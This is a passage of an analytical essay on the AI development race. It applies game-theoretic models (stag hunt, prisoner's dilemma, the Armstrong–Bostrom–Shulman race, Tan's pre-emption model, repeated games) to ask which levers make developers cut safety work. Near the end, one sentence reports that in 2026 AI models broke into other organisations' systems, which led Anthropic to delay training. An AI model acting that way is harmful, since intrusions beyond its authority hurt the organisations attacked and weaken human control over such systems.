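Some developers may defect because they misjudge the payoffs, thinking the dangers are negligible or that their interests conflict more than they do. Askell and colleagues also worry about companies that care too much about beating their rivals and too little about their own results.

That concern can be large enough to change the game. In the stag hunt where c is 5, suppose each developer dislikes being behind and so subtracts a fraction of its rival's payoff from its own. Once the fraction passes one sixth, exploiting a careful rival seems better than cooperating with it, and the developers are back in a prisoner's dilemma. Persuading them to care less about rank would restore the stag hunt. But if customers and researchers prefer whichever company is ahead, rank affects income, so a company isn't mistaken to watch it closely.

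The strategy works best when two developers share a concern without knowing it. For example, both may fear the same accident, each assuming that the other doesn't. Public statements can correct this easily, because each developer then knows the other's view and knows that the other knows its own. Askell and colleagues mention the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017, whose signatories committed to avoiding an arms race, but concede that such statements are still abstract.

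Accurate information can also reduce cooperation. In the same stag hunt, a developer that puts p at 0.8 will cooperate, but it will stop if good evidence shows that p is 0.6. Another developer may learn that a head start is worth more than it had thought. The strategy assumes that most of developers' mistakes are pessimistic. That may be true, but the paper includes no measurements of what developers believe.

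#### Joint research

Joint research can change the payoffs directly if it makes safety work quicker. In the invented market, a developer that skipped the three-month tests took 20 points of market share from its rival. If the companies built a shared tool that caught the same faults in one month, and the gain shrank in proportion to the head start, a developer that skipped the tests would gain about 7 points and still lose 15 to accidents.

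If the rival tests, a developer gets about 42 by skipping the tests and 50 by running them. If the rival doesn't test, the developer gets 35 by skipping and about 43 by testing. Each developer therefore tests regardless of what the other does, so neither has to trust the other. In this market, any tool that cut testing time below two and a quarter months would have the same effect. This result is the best support for the claim that joint research reduces both exposure and advantage.

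How joint research affects safety depends heavily on what the companies research together. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) models developers that deploy a system once its value passes a certain level. In the model, working together makes the projects more valuable without changing that level, so the developers deploy sooner. They then have less time for safety research, and the expected damage rises unless a fee makes them pay for it.

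The model gives the chance that a system is safe after a period τ of safety research as 1 − e^(−λτ), where λ is the speed at which researchers learn. If λ is 0.5 a year, a figure invented for illustration, four years of research leave a 14 per cent chance of failure and three years leave 22 per cent. The result depends on the assumption that cooperation speeds up the whole project, which work limited to testing tools might not do. In practice, though, it is hard to separate safety work from work that speeds up the project, because a technique that makes a model more reliable usually also makes it more useful. The risk of speeding up the whole project is an exception to the claim that the four strategies are unlikely to do much harm.

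AI companies already do some joint work. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) describes programmes on biological risks, cyber security, company safety frameworks and information-sharing. Because this is an industry body's account of its own progress, it is better evidence that companies are willing to meet than that they have changed how they build models. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that joint testing and pooled resources could reduce catastrophic risks, but that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter companies from even clearly beneficial collaboration.

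#### Openness to oversight

Askell and colleagues suggest measures such as explaining release decisions, admitting outside visitors and paying people who find faults. They do not ask for complete openness, because companies have good reasons to protect private data, systems that are easy to misuse and code tied to their own infrastructure. They point out that some governments have given the difficulty of monitoring autonomous weapons as a reason not to accept strict rules on them.

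Companies have since become more open about their plans. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, reports in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that twenty companies had agreed to publish policies on the severe risks of their most advanced models, and twelve had done so by December 2025. Such a policy states what a company intends to do. It raises p only if rivals believe it, and may lower p if they find it weak.

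The paper also says that openness reduces exposure and advantage, but in a single round it changes neither b nor c. A company that cooperates while its rival defects loses the same amount whether or not it can see the defection. Openness reduces the advantage only if someone reacts to what it reveals, such as customers leaving or a regulator imposing a fine.

Askell and colleagues think openness is especially powerful when developers increase it in stages, which they say reduces the temptation to defect at each stage. Suppose two developers in the stag hunt open ten projects to each other's inspectors, one at a time, with a tenth of the stakes on each. All four payoffs shrink by the same proportion, so the trust threshold is still 0.75. But a developer that trusts a defector loses 0.3 instead of 3, and it learns something before deciding about the next project. Starting small can therefore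 make sense even for a developer whose trust is below the threshold, provided that what it learns is worth more than the small loss it expects.

#### Incentives

Askell and colleagues argue that well-designed incentives could improve all five factors. They list praise and criticism, money, legal penalties and benefits specific to AI. Any single incentive improves only some of the factors. A payment to every developer that cooperates raises a and b, whereas a fine on every developer that defects lowers c and d. Trust improves only if rivals know about the incentive and expect it to work.

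One suggested reward is early access to the newest computing hardware. AI companies would value this highly, but it would also help the recipient build more capable models sooner, and a rival that expected this might cut its own safety work to keep up.

A footnote raises a possibility that none of the five factors captures, which is that one developer could pay the other to cooperate. Suppose that mutual cooperation is worth 7 to A and 4 to B, while mutual defection is worth 3 to A and 5 to B. Cooperation raises their combined payoff from 8 to 11, but B would refuse it. If A pays B 2 to cooperate, both gain. Looking for such a bargain requires comparing the two developers' payoffs, which is easy to forget when applying the factors to one developer at a time.

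### Which lever to try first

The rule behind the framework gives a rough way to start ranking the levers, though the framework itself does not rank them. Raising a or cutting c by one point adds p to the value of cooperating relative to defecting, while raising b or cutting d by one point adds 1 − p. If a developer puts p at 0.8, reducing the advantage by one point therefore does four times as much for cooperation as reducing exposure by one point, and at 0.2 the ratio is reversed.

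This suggests reducing the temptation to cheat where developers mostly trust each other, and protecting careful developers where they don't, as long as a is already greater than c. But the payoffs alone don't show how much money or effort each change would take. A government might need years of litigation to lower c by one point, while a few large customers could raise b by one point by promising to wait for a tested model.

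Askell and colleagues observe that any change that solves a prisoner's dilemma will also solve a stag hunt, but the reverse does not hold. For those unsure which game they face, cutting the advantage below the value of mutual cooperation is an especially safe choice, because it also removes the reason to defect in chicken.

Laboratory experiments offer another way to rank the levers, by showing which payoffs people respond to. Mengel (2018), in *Risk and Temptation*, analysed 96 studies of the prisoner's dilemma with more than 3,500 participants. Exposure best explained how often people cooperated in games played once, while the temptation to exploit a cooperator best explained it in games with a fixed number of rounds.

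Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, dispute the finding about single games. Some of the games in Mengel's data were not strictly prisoner's dilemmas, and in others mutual cooperation did not produce the largest total payoff. When the researchers removed these games and accounted for the gain from mutual cooperation, neither exposure nor temptation had a significant effect.

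They then ran three experiments with 1,993 people. The two main ones used eight games that varied the payoff gaps independently. People consistently cooperated more when mutual cooperation paid much better than mutual defection. Exposure made no significant difference. Temptation reduced cooperation when the same people played all eight games, but not when each person played only one. An earlier paper from the same research centre, *Risk, Temptation, and Efficiency in Prisoner's Dilemmas* (2020), found that temptation had the strongest influence, partly because it made people less confident that the other player would cooperate.

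These results fit poorly with the rule, which says no one should cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma. The rule also compares a with c and b with d, but the gap between a and d influenced people most reliably. The participants were students and online workers, and a company with analysts and shareholders may follow its own payoffs more closely. Even so, the framework is safer as a guide to what might matter than as a forecast of what people will do.

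### What the table leaves out

For two players with two actions each, the five factors are a complete checklist that someone can go through in an afternoon. Filling in all four cells of the payoff table also helps an analyst notice a missing outcome. Jervis describes a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway towards the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia did and if both did, and favoured building. It never mentioned the possibility that neither would build, which Jervis says strongly biased the analysis.

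The table omits side effects. Jervis thought that the fear of being exploited was the strongest force driving states into arms races, and that states that could survive being cheated found it easier to cooperate because they could wait to see what others did instead of defecting as a precaution. An AI developer with loyal customers and plenty of cash might likewise finish its tests after a rival's release and still recover. But Jervis added that a state that feels safe because it is stronger than all the others gives them more to fear. Helping one careful developer build a commanding lead would make it less exposed but its rivals more so. In his view, the best arrangement is one where a state loses little if it is cheated but loses a lot if cooperation breaks down altogether.

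The framework also doesn't identify who can act. A regulator can reduce exposure by keeping untested models off the market, and large customers can do it by refusing to buy them. Both measures raise b, but a developer would have to lobby officials to bring about the first and persuade its competitors' customers to bring about the second.

### More than one round and more than two actions

The table describes a single interaction, but companies interact repeatedly, which is a common objection to the framework. Askell and colleagues agree that a real race would unfold over many interactions, and think their single-round examples are likely to make the problem look harder than it is. When interactions repeat, defecting is less profitable because others may retaliate, and cooperating is worth more because it may lead to future cooperation. A repeated prisoner's dilemma can therefore come to resemble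 a stag hunt.

They say the main change needed is to the definition of trust. Instead of a single probability that the rival cooperates, a developer needs both the probability that the rival will cooperate if the developer does and the probability that the rival will defect if the developer does. If both probabilities are t, then with the original prisoner's dilemma payoffs, cooperating has an expected payoff of 6t and defecting has one of 8(1 − t) + 3t, so cooperating is better once t passes about 0.73. High enough trust is now sufficient by itself to make cooperating the better choice, which it could not do in a single round. But this makes sense only if the rival sees what the developer has done before choosing its response.

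That condition leads to another objection, that transparency should be a sixth factor. If developers never learn what their rivals did, a hundred rounds are no better than one. Askell and colleagues treat transparency as a way to build trust, which is all it can do in a single round. With repetition, it also affects the advantage from defecting, because the longer a defection goes unnoticed, the longer the defector keeps its gains. The objection is therefore right about long races. Askell and colleagues qualify their optimism in a footnote, noting that if AI advances extremely fast, the race may be more like a single round.

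Analysing one round at a time can also give the wrong diagnosis. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which players choose safe or unsafe development each round, with a = 1, b = 0.6, c = 2.4 and d = 2. Taken alone, a round is a deadlock, since both players do better when both are unsafe, and they seem to have nothing to agree about. But unsafe choices add to the risk of losing everything by the end of the race. Over the whole race, two players who are always safe expect 59 each, and two who are always unsafe expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Once the risk is above about 13 per cent, both would be better off if both always played safe.

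Two actions may also be too few to describe what an agreement requires of each developer. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models the call to pace frontier development with two companies and a safety threshold that rises steadily as safety research and institutions improve. In one pattern of play it studies, the company behind always races. The company ahead races until it is a chosen distance above the threshold, then pauses until the threshold or its rival catches up. When the two are level, both pause if they are close enough to the threshold and race if they are far beyond it. A cooperate-or-defect table would record the follower as defecting in every round it spends behind, although its racing is part of the pattern and can end the leader's pause.

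## Checking which way a lever pushes: models of the race

A payoff table treats careful and careless development as fixed options and shows which one a developer prefers. It leaves out how developers change their behaviour when their situation improves. Suppose an untested system has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster and a tested system has a 2 per cent chance. A new monitoring tool halves the risk from untested systems to 5 per cent. If every developer keeps testing, the tool changes nothing. But if developers decide the tests are no longer worth the delay, the risk rises from 2 per cent to 5 per cent, even though neither kind of system has become more dangerous.

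Formal models of races can show this kind of reaction, because each developer in them chooses how much safety to give up while expecting its rivals to do the same. In some of these models, popular levers increase the danger. That result often depends on a single assumption, so it is useful to know which one.

### A race in which teams choose how careful to be

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a model that later authors have extended. It appeared in the journal *AI & Society* in 2016. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, under these rules:

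1. Each of n teams has a capability, which is a random number between 0 and µ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. A team's score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score finishes first.
4. The winner's AI works with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster.
5. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works.

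The letter e stands for enmity. At 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The letter µ stands for how much skill matters. When µ is large, the gaps in skill between teams are usually too wide for a team to close by skimping on precautions.

Now take two teams that know each other's capability, and let Δ be the leader's head start. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by going below s − Δ. Overtaking is then worth almost s − Δ to the follower, since that is the chance that its own AI works. Staying behind is worth (1 − e)s. The follower therefore stays behind as long as

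(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, or s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing its lead, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is larger than 1. This matches the result in the paper.

With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.3, which leaves a 70 per cent chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader's safety level rises to 0.6. If the leader raised it to 0.8, the follower would cut its own to just under 0.5 and overtake, because its expected payoff would then be just under 0.5, compared with 0.4 from losing. Once enmity is 0.3 or less, the leader takes every precaution.

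The formula also implies that helping the team in second place can make the leader less careful. A government might give such help to keep a market competitive, or to make a careful follower less exposed. But if the help cuts the lead from 0.3 to 0.1, the leader's safety at enmity 0.5 falls from 0.6 to 0.2, even though nobody's attitude to danger has changed.

### When teams know more about each other

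Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know less. The winning team's safety level, which can't exceed 1, depends on what the teams know.

| What each team knows | Winner's safety |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | µ/(en) |
| Only its own capability, x | x/(en − e + 1) |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/e |

In 2013 it was fair to describe AI teams as not knowing their own capability, since organisations knew what staff and money they had but not how hard the problem was. That description fits less well now that developers can try out each other's released models.

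The overall chance of disaster is an average over all the capabilities that two teams might have. The percentages below come from putting sample values into the paper's formulas.

| Enmity | µ | Know nothing | Know their own | Know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In the first two rows, each increase in knowledge makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, but a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too, which is unlikely when µ is large. Teams that know everyone's capability take risks whenever the race is close, even if they are strong.

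The last row is an exception, where knowing the rival's capability makes the race safer because many weak teams discover that they are too far behind for a gamble to be worthwhile. Armstrong and colleagues mention this exception in the body of the paper, but in the abstract they write without qualification that more knowledge means more danger, which will mislead readers who stop there.

Their model also assumes that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replace this with a contest that luck can decide. If two states have scores k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

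1 / (1 + exp[−m(k₁ − k₂)]).

They call m the decisiveness of the race. A state that is 0.2 ahead wins 55 per cent of the time if m is 1, 77 per cent if m is 6 and 98 per cent if m is 20. As m grows without limit, this becomes the model of Armstrong and colleagues.

Decisive races are usually more dangerous, because giving up a little safety then greatly raises the chance of winning. Decisiveness also determines whether making capabilities public reduces or increases the danger. In the main simulation, where enmity is 0.9 and µ is 1.44, disclosure reduces the danger when decisiveness (m) is below about 6 and increases it above that. States that know no one's capability, including their own, are never in more danger than states that know only their own.

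Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that a race is likely to be decisive when the new technology refines an existing one, and much less likely to be when researchers are still looking for a method that works. By that reasoning, disclosure would help early in a field's development and do harm late in it. Developers competing to release a slightly better version of a current model would be in the more dangerous position.

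The paper illustrates the results with cases from the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". American officials could not check, believed they were far behind and built missiles in a hurry. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Credible disclosure might have prevented that race. The launch of the Sputnik satellite, by contrast, showed the Americans that they were narrowly behind, and they sped up a programme that President Eisenhower had not treated as urgent. These cases make the mechanism easier to believe but don't test it, because the paper selects one case for each combination of secrecy and distance, and domestic politics could explain some of the same decisions.

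Both papers are about knowledge of capability, which is different from knowledge of conduct. An inspector's report that a rival has completed its safety tests gives a developer a reason to trust that rival, but if the inspector also reports that the rival's next model is almost as good as the developer's own, the developer may speed up. A disclosure scheme that aims to build trust should keep the two kinds of report separate where possible.

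Sharing the capability itself has yet another effect. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) considers laboratories that publish every capability finding immediately. They slow to the pace they would have chosen together, because none can get ahead and each bears all the danger its research adds. In the older model, two equally capable teams take no precautions at all, because either could pull ahead by skimping on safety. Laboratories in Gan's ideal case can't pull ahead this way. Gan accepts that real releases are late and incomplete, so publishing some findings may produce close rivals who can still overtake each other.

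### When safer technology leads to more risk-taking

The monitoring tool in the opening example failed because it made carelessness less dangerous. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) study this effect, which they call risk compensation, in a preliminary draft titled *Safety Not Guaranteed*. In their model, two states gain technical knowledge over time, partly by luck, so the one behind may catch up. In each period, a state can wait and learn more, or it can build either the most powerful version of the technology within its reach or a weaker one that it understands better. Building the powerful version improves a state's chance of winning, but it also raises the risk of a disaster that would hurt its rival as well as itself.

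A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the effect works. Suppose that skipping the tests raises a developer's chance of winning by 10 percentage points, that winning is worth 100 more to it than losing, and that it would lose 200 in a disaster. Skipping the tests then has an expected gain of 10. Each percentage point added to the chance of disaster has an expected loss of 2, so the developer skips the tests if they would lower that chance by less than 5 points. If testing lowers it to 2 per cent, the developer skips the tests when the chance without them is below 7 per cent.

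| Danger of an untested system | What the developer does | Actual danger |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Tests | 2% |
| 5% | Skips the tests | 5% |
| 1% | Skips the tests | 1% |

A large improvement in safety reduces the danger, but a modest one increases it. Stafford and colleagues similarly find that further safety improvements reduce the danger only after the technology has become safe enough.

Enmity moves that point. If winning instead of losing is worth 200, the developer skips the tests whenever the danger is below 12 per cent. It already skips them at 10 per cent, so a tool that halves the danger of an untested system halves the actual danger. A safety discovery is more likely to help when relations between rivals are worse, because they have less caution left to lose. Even so, more enmity never reduces the risk of disaster in this model, and often increases it.

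The effect of safety work depends on what it makes easier. The shared testing tool in the previous section cut testing from three months to one, so careful developers lost less time and the reward for skipping the tests shrank. The same happens in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. If each unit of safety lowers a team's score by only half as much, a lead of 0.3 has the effect of a lead of 0.6, and the leader's safety at enmity 1 doubles from 0.3 to 0.6. Funders of safety research in a race therefore need to know whether it makes the careful route faster or the careless route less dangerous. Some research will do both, and its overall effect will depend on the size of each change.

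Stafford and colleagues also disagree with the simpler models about the value of a lead. If enmity is only moderate, or the follower is very weak, the follower doesn't use the risky technology while it is behind, so a wide gap is safer than a close race. But a capable follower that hates losing may gamble on a version it barely understands, and the danger drops if it catches up. They compare this follower to a runner who is just far enough behind that the only way to win is to cut a corner. Leaders may take more risks in response.

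Anyone who wants to keep one careful developer ahead may therefore also have to reduce a strong rival's fear of losing.

### The number of rivals and the resources they have

Adding rivals usually increases the danger. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, with enmity at 1 and µ at 2, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 42 to 67 per cent if everyone's capability is public, and from 33 to 67 per cent if teams know only their own. With more teams, the best two are likely to be closer in capability, and each team has a smaller chance of winning if it plays safe.

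Adding teams can instead lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one. At enmity 0.5 and µ of 5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3 per cent to about 1.3 per cent.

Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, but whether a merger helps depends on which teams merge. Their model doesn't specify how capable a merged team would be. If the second and third teams pooled their skills and came within 0.1 of a leader that had been 0.3 ahead, the leader would have fewer rivals but a smaller lead, and it would cut its precautions.

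*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide a limited budget between speed and safety. Money spent on speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while money spent on safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI. In the model, when the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms together spend more on speed and less on safety, so AGI comes sooner and is more dangerous.

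In their model, once the number of firms passes a critical level, a firm expects to lose rather than gain by achieving AGI, but it races anyway. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the authors work, quotes Dziuda's explanation: "Because other firms are racing." A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win.

Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the same critical number. Extra resources can make AGI safer when there are few firms, because each can do more safety work alongside its research, but they make it more dangerous when there are many. A limit on computer chips could therefore reduce the risk in a crowded industry and increase it in a concentrated one. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors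 and then supporting those that remain.

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, extra resources have no effect if they raise every team's capability by the same amount, because only the gaps between teams matter. A crowded race is dangerous in both models, but for different reasons, and the models have different implications for whether a government should subsidize everyone's computing.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm can sometimes benefit from credibly committing to a slower, safer approach, because its competitors slow down in response. In Gan's model, however, rivals slow down only partly when one laboratory holds back, so its restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds them all. Neither result supports the common claim that restraint by one company is pointless, but how much it achieves is an open question.

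### Deploying at an expected loss

Many people assume that if a disaster were bad enough, fear of it would stop the race. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a working paper revised in May 2026, argues that it would not. Two players are ready to deploy AGI. Let V be its value, I the cost of deploying it and π the chance that it is safe. A failure costs each player D, whoever caused it. The player that deploys first, the leader, keeps all of V except a share S, which goes to the follower. Their expected payoffs are

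Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The term for the disaster is the same in both lines. It therefore drops out when a player compares leading with following, and leading is better once V exceeds

I / [(1 − 2S)π].

Deployment is worth more than zero only if V exceeds

[I + (1 − π)D] / [(1 − S)π].

Suppose the winner takes everything, so S is 0, and π is 0.8, I is 8 and D is 100. Leading beats following once V passes 10, but deployment makes an expected profit only once V passes 35. A player with a system worth 30 expects to lose 4 by deploying it and 20 by letting its rival go first, so it deploys. Tan calls the range from 10 to 35 the "suicide region". If D rises to 1,000, the region stretches from 10 to 260. A worse disaster gives neither player a reason to wait, and it widens the range where deployment is a mistake for both.

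This limits how much shared downside, one of the five factors, can encourage cooperation. Suppose a shared disaster lowers a developer's payoff from cooperating alone by as much as its payoff from mutual defection. If the developer expects its rival to defect, it is then no more willing to cooperate than before.

The result depends heavily on what each player expects to happen if it waits. Tan assumes that the rival will deploy at that moment, with the same chance of failure. If the rival would hold back too, waiting would be worth 0 and deploying would be worth −4, or −184 with the larger disaster, so the size of the disaster would matter a great deal. Waiting also gives safety research more time. If both players waited until π reached 0.9, the leader would expect 9 instead of −4 and the follower −10 instead of −20. Tan acknowledges that models in which players choose whether to start racing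 can reach cooperation, and says that the paper describes a race already under way. Its conclusion is best read as describing the last stage, after trust has gone. Whether rivals would wait for each other earlier depends on how they can respond as the race goes on, as they do in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*.

The problem gets worse if a player thinks its own system is more likely to be safe than its rival's. The disaster then no longer cancels out, and leading gains an extra D(π_self − π_rival), which Tan calls the saviour premium. With the earlier numbers and a rival whose chance of success is 0.7, a disaster loss of 50 lowers the commercial value at which a player deploys from 10 to 3.75. With a loss of 100, it would deploy a system that had no commercial value. The players most afraid of a catastrophe then have the strongest reason to hurry, so a campaign that stresses how terrible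 it would be could speed up a developer that trusts only itself.

Tan also argues that warning shots, meaning disasters that fall short of ending civilization, will not slow the race, because the winner will still take everything. That follows if a warning shot changes only the players' estimate of D, but it could also change their estimate of π or lead a government to act. If an accident convinces both players that π is 0.4 instead of 0.8, the value at which they deploy doubles from 10 to 20, because they are less likely to collect the prize. Tan's remedies are liability and a share of the prize for the loser, which both make leading less attractive relative to following.

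In 2026, Anthropic delayed training its next model by six weeks after a summer in which AI models had broken into other organisations' systems. This is a little evidence that warnings can have some effect. But it was a short delay by one company, whose next model was unlikely to decide the whole race, so it doesn't show what two rivals would do if a decisive win were within reach.

### The levers compared

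The table covers only the levers each model includes. "Information" means knowledge of capability, and "safer shortcuts" means that skipping precautions has become less dangerous.

| Lever | Model | Effect on risk | Assumption behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer rivals | Armstrong and colleagues | Usually lower; can be higher if teams know only their own capability | The remaining teams' capabilities stay the same |
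| Fewer rivals | Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Lower | The industry's total resources are fixed |
| Larger lead | Armstrong and colleagues | Lower | Both teams know the gap and the higher score always wins |
| Larger lead | Emery-Xu and colleagues | Lower if the gap is public | A distant follower sees that skimping gains it little |
| Larger lead | Stafford and colleagues | Lower if enmity is moderate or the follower weak; higher if enmity is high and the follower capable | The follower can gamble on a version it understands poorly |
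| Less enmity | Armstrong and colleagues, Emery-Xu and colleagues, Stafford and colleagues | Lower or unchanged | A disaster harms every racer |
| Less enmity, as a larger share for the loser | Tan | Players wait for a more valuable system | The rival will deploy if the player doesn't |
| More information | Armstrong and colleagues | Lowest with none; revealing rivals' capabilities can raise or lower it | The higher score always wins |
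| More information | Emery-Xu and colleagues | Public knowledge lowers it in an uncertain race and can raise it in a decisive one | Both states know how decisive the race is |
| Cheaper safety | Armstrong and colleagues | Lower | Skipping precautions stays as dangerous as before |
| Safer shortcuts | Stafford and colleagues | Can be higher until the technology is safe enough | States had been avoiding the riskiest versions |
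| More resources | Armstrong and colleagues | Unchanged if all gain equally | Only the gaps between teams count |
| More resources | Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Lower with few firms, higher with many | Firms divide their resources between speed and safety |

Three of the models vary enmity directly, and reducing it doesn't raise the risk in any of them, so reducing enmity is a good choice when you don't know which model fits. But enmity may be the hardest factor to change, since a company can't easily talk its rivals out of wanting to win. Making safety cheaper also lowers the risk, but only one model in the table includes it.

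The direction of most of the other levers depends on quantities that nobody has estimated, such as m for the contest between today's developers and how much speed a company gains by cutting a given amount of safety work. Nobody knows whether the current number of leading companies is above or below the critical number, so the models can't predict whether giving them all more computing power would help.

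Gan comes closest to calibrating a model of the race, though much is still missing. The model covers the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three racing laboratories complete this period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule they would take 69 months, and the chance would fall to about 4 per cent. But the 18 months and the 75 per cent are judgements from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing laboratories put half of their computing power into research, and sets the strength of the contest so that they choose that share.

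The contest's large role in the results therefore comes partly from the assumptions. The contest explains 65 per cent of the difference in risk between racing and a common rule, averaged over the two orders in which one can remove the causes. It explains 44 per cent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent. No strength of contest produces the assumed behaviour if the whole period takes less than about 13 months. Gan states these limits and calls the calibration illustrative.

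Developers already have some of the missing evidence. Their records would show how much, if at all, testing time shrank when a rival was about to launch, which would help determine whether small leads matter in the race.

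## Adding repetition: when rivals can hold each other to a slower pace

If a developer skips its tests this spring, its competitors may respond by dropping theirs by the autumn. A developer that cares enough about what happens in the autumn may keep testing in the spring, even if no court or regulator pressures it to. The static models of the race leave this out because each developer chooses only once.

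### How states cooperate without a government above them

Political scientists worked on this problem during the Cold War, because no world government could make the United States or the Soviet Union keep a promise. Jervis, whose list of ways to encourage cooperation matches the five factors, built his account around the security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could raid any coast and cut off any colony. Two countries can therefore end up in an arms race that neither wanted.

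The dilemma is worse when leaders don't see it. In 1949 Dean Acheson, the American Secretary of State, told senators that the NATO treaty was aimed only at aggressors, and that any country that felt threatened by it should remember that the guilty flee when nobody is chasing them. An official who believes this will treat every objection as proof of bad intentions. Jervis also warned against the opposite mistake, which British leaders made in the 1930s when they thought Hitler had limited grievances and treated an aggressor as merely insecure. Developers have the same difficulty judging each other, since frightened and predatory companies will both hurry.

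Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, grouped the conditions for cooperation under three headings: the payoffs, the "shadow of the future" and the number of players. The shadow of the future is the effect of expected later dealings on a decision made today. It encourages cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, because a player that defects now makes others less likely to cooperate later. In chicken it can make cooperation harder, because a driver who expects to meet the same opponent again has a reason to build a reputation for never swerving.

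Players can offset this by reciprocating, which means cooperating with those who cooperated last time and defecting against those who didn't. Oye points out that a player has to recognize what the other did, which is difficult if they define defection differently, as the United States and the Soviet Union did during détente. It also has to control its own conduct well enough to respond, but a state's defence planners tend to resist cancelling a weapon even when a rival has cancelled its own. A developer that has promised customers a launch date could find it equally hard to slow down when its rivals do.

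### How much the future has to count

Suppose two developers play the earlier prisoner's dilemma (a = 6, b = 0, c = 8, d = 3) repeatedly. Both follow a grim trigger strategy, cooperating until the other defects and then defecting forever. Let δ be the weight of the future, the value today of one point in the next round. If δ is 0.5, a point next round is worth half a point now, and a point in the round after that is worth a quarter.

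A developer that always cooperates gets a in every round, which is worth a/(1 − δ) in total. One that defects gets c once and d in every later round, which is worth c + δd/(1 − δ). Cooperating is worth at least as much when

δ ≥ (c − a)/(c − d).

With these payoffs, cooperation can last only if the weight on the future is at least 0.4. Below that, the extra 2 points today outweigh the loss of 3 points in every later round.

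Exposure, b, no longer appears in the formula, because a developer that expects its rival to follow the grim trigger doesn't expect to cooperate alone. Exposure still affects whether developers are willing to start cooperating. Defecting in every round is also an equilibrium at any value of δ, so a high enough δ makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

The formula assumes that the rival notices a defection after one round. If the detection lag is k rounds, the defector collects c for k rounds before the punishment begins, and the condition becomes

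δᵏ ≥ (c − a)/(c − d).

| Rounds before the rival reacts | Lowest weight that supports cooperation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.74 |
| 6 | 0.86 |

The weight is a developer's patience multiplied by the chance that the race will continue. Suppose a developer values next year's profit at 90 per cent of this year's. If it sees a 50 per cent chance that someone will win the race before then, its weight is 0.45, which is just enough to keep it cooperating when rivals react after one round. If it puts that chance at 60 per cent, its weight is 0.36 and it defects. Even patient companies can therefore abandon an agreement if they believe the decisive breakthrough is close.

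If both developers know which round is the last, neither has anything to lose by defecting in it. Neither then has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Oye thought this mattered little for states, which generally don't know when their dealings will end. Developers don't know either, but a company convinced that its next model will decide the race will behave as if it were in the last round.

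Small steps limit what a developer loses by trusting a defector and give the future more weight. In Oye's example, the two sides of a deal to buy a billion barrels of oil for $30 billion are less tempted to cheat if deliveries and payments come in instalments. More frequent checks have a similar effect on a safety agreement. A developer that gives next year a weight of 0.3 will defect if its rivals learn about its conduct once a year. If they learn every quarter, the weight from one quarter to the next is about 0.74, since 0.74 to the fourth power is about 0.3. The developer is no more patient than before, but it can gain from defecting for only three months before its rivals find out, instead of twelve.

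Permanent punishment is also harsher than it needs to be. If both developers defect for two rounds after a violation and then go back to cooperating, the weight has to be about 0.46 instead of 0.4, or 0.67 if they defect for only one round. These milder punishments are one way to provide the forgiveness that Askell and colleagues favour. Suppose each round has a 5 per cent chance that one developer misreads honest conduct as a defection. Under a grim trigger, cooperation then has a 40 per cent chance of collapsing within ten rounds. With a two-round punishment, each developer loses 6 points from the same mistake, but the agreement survives.

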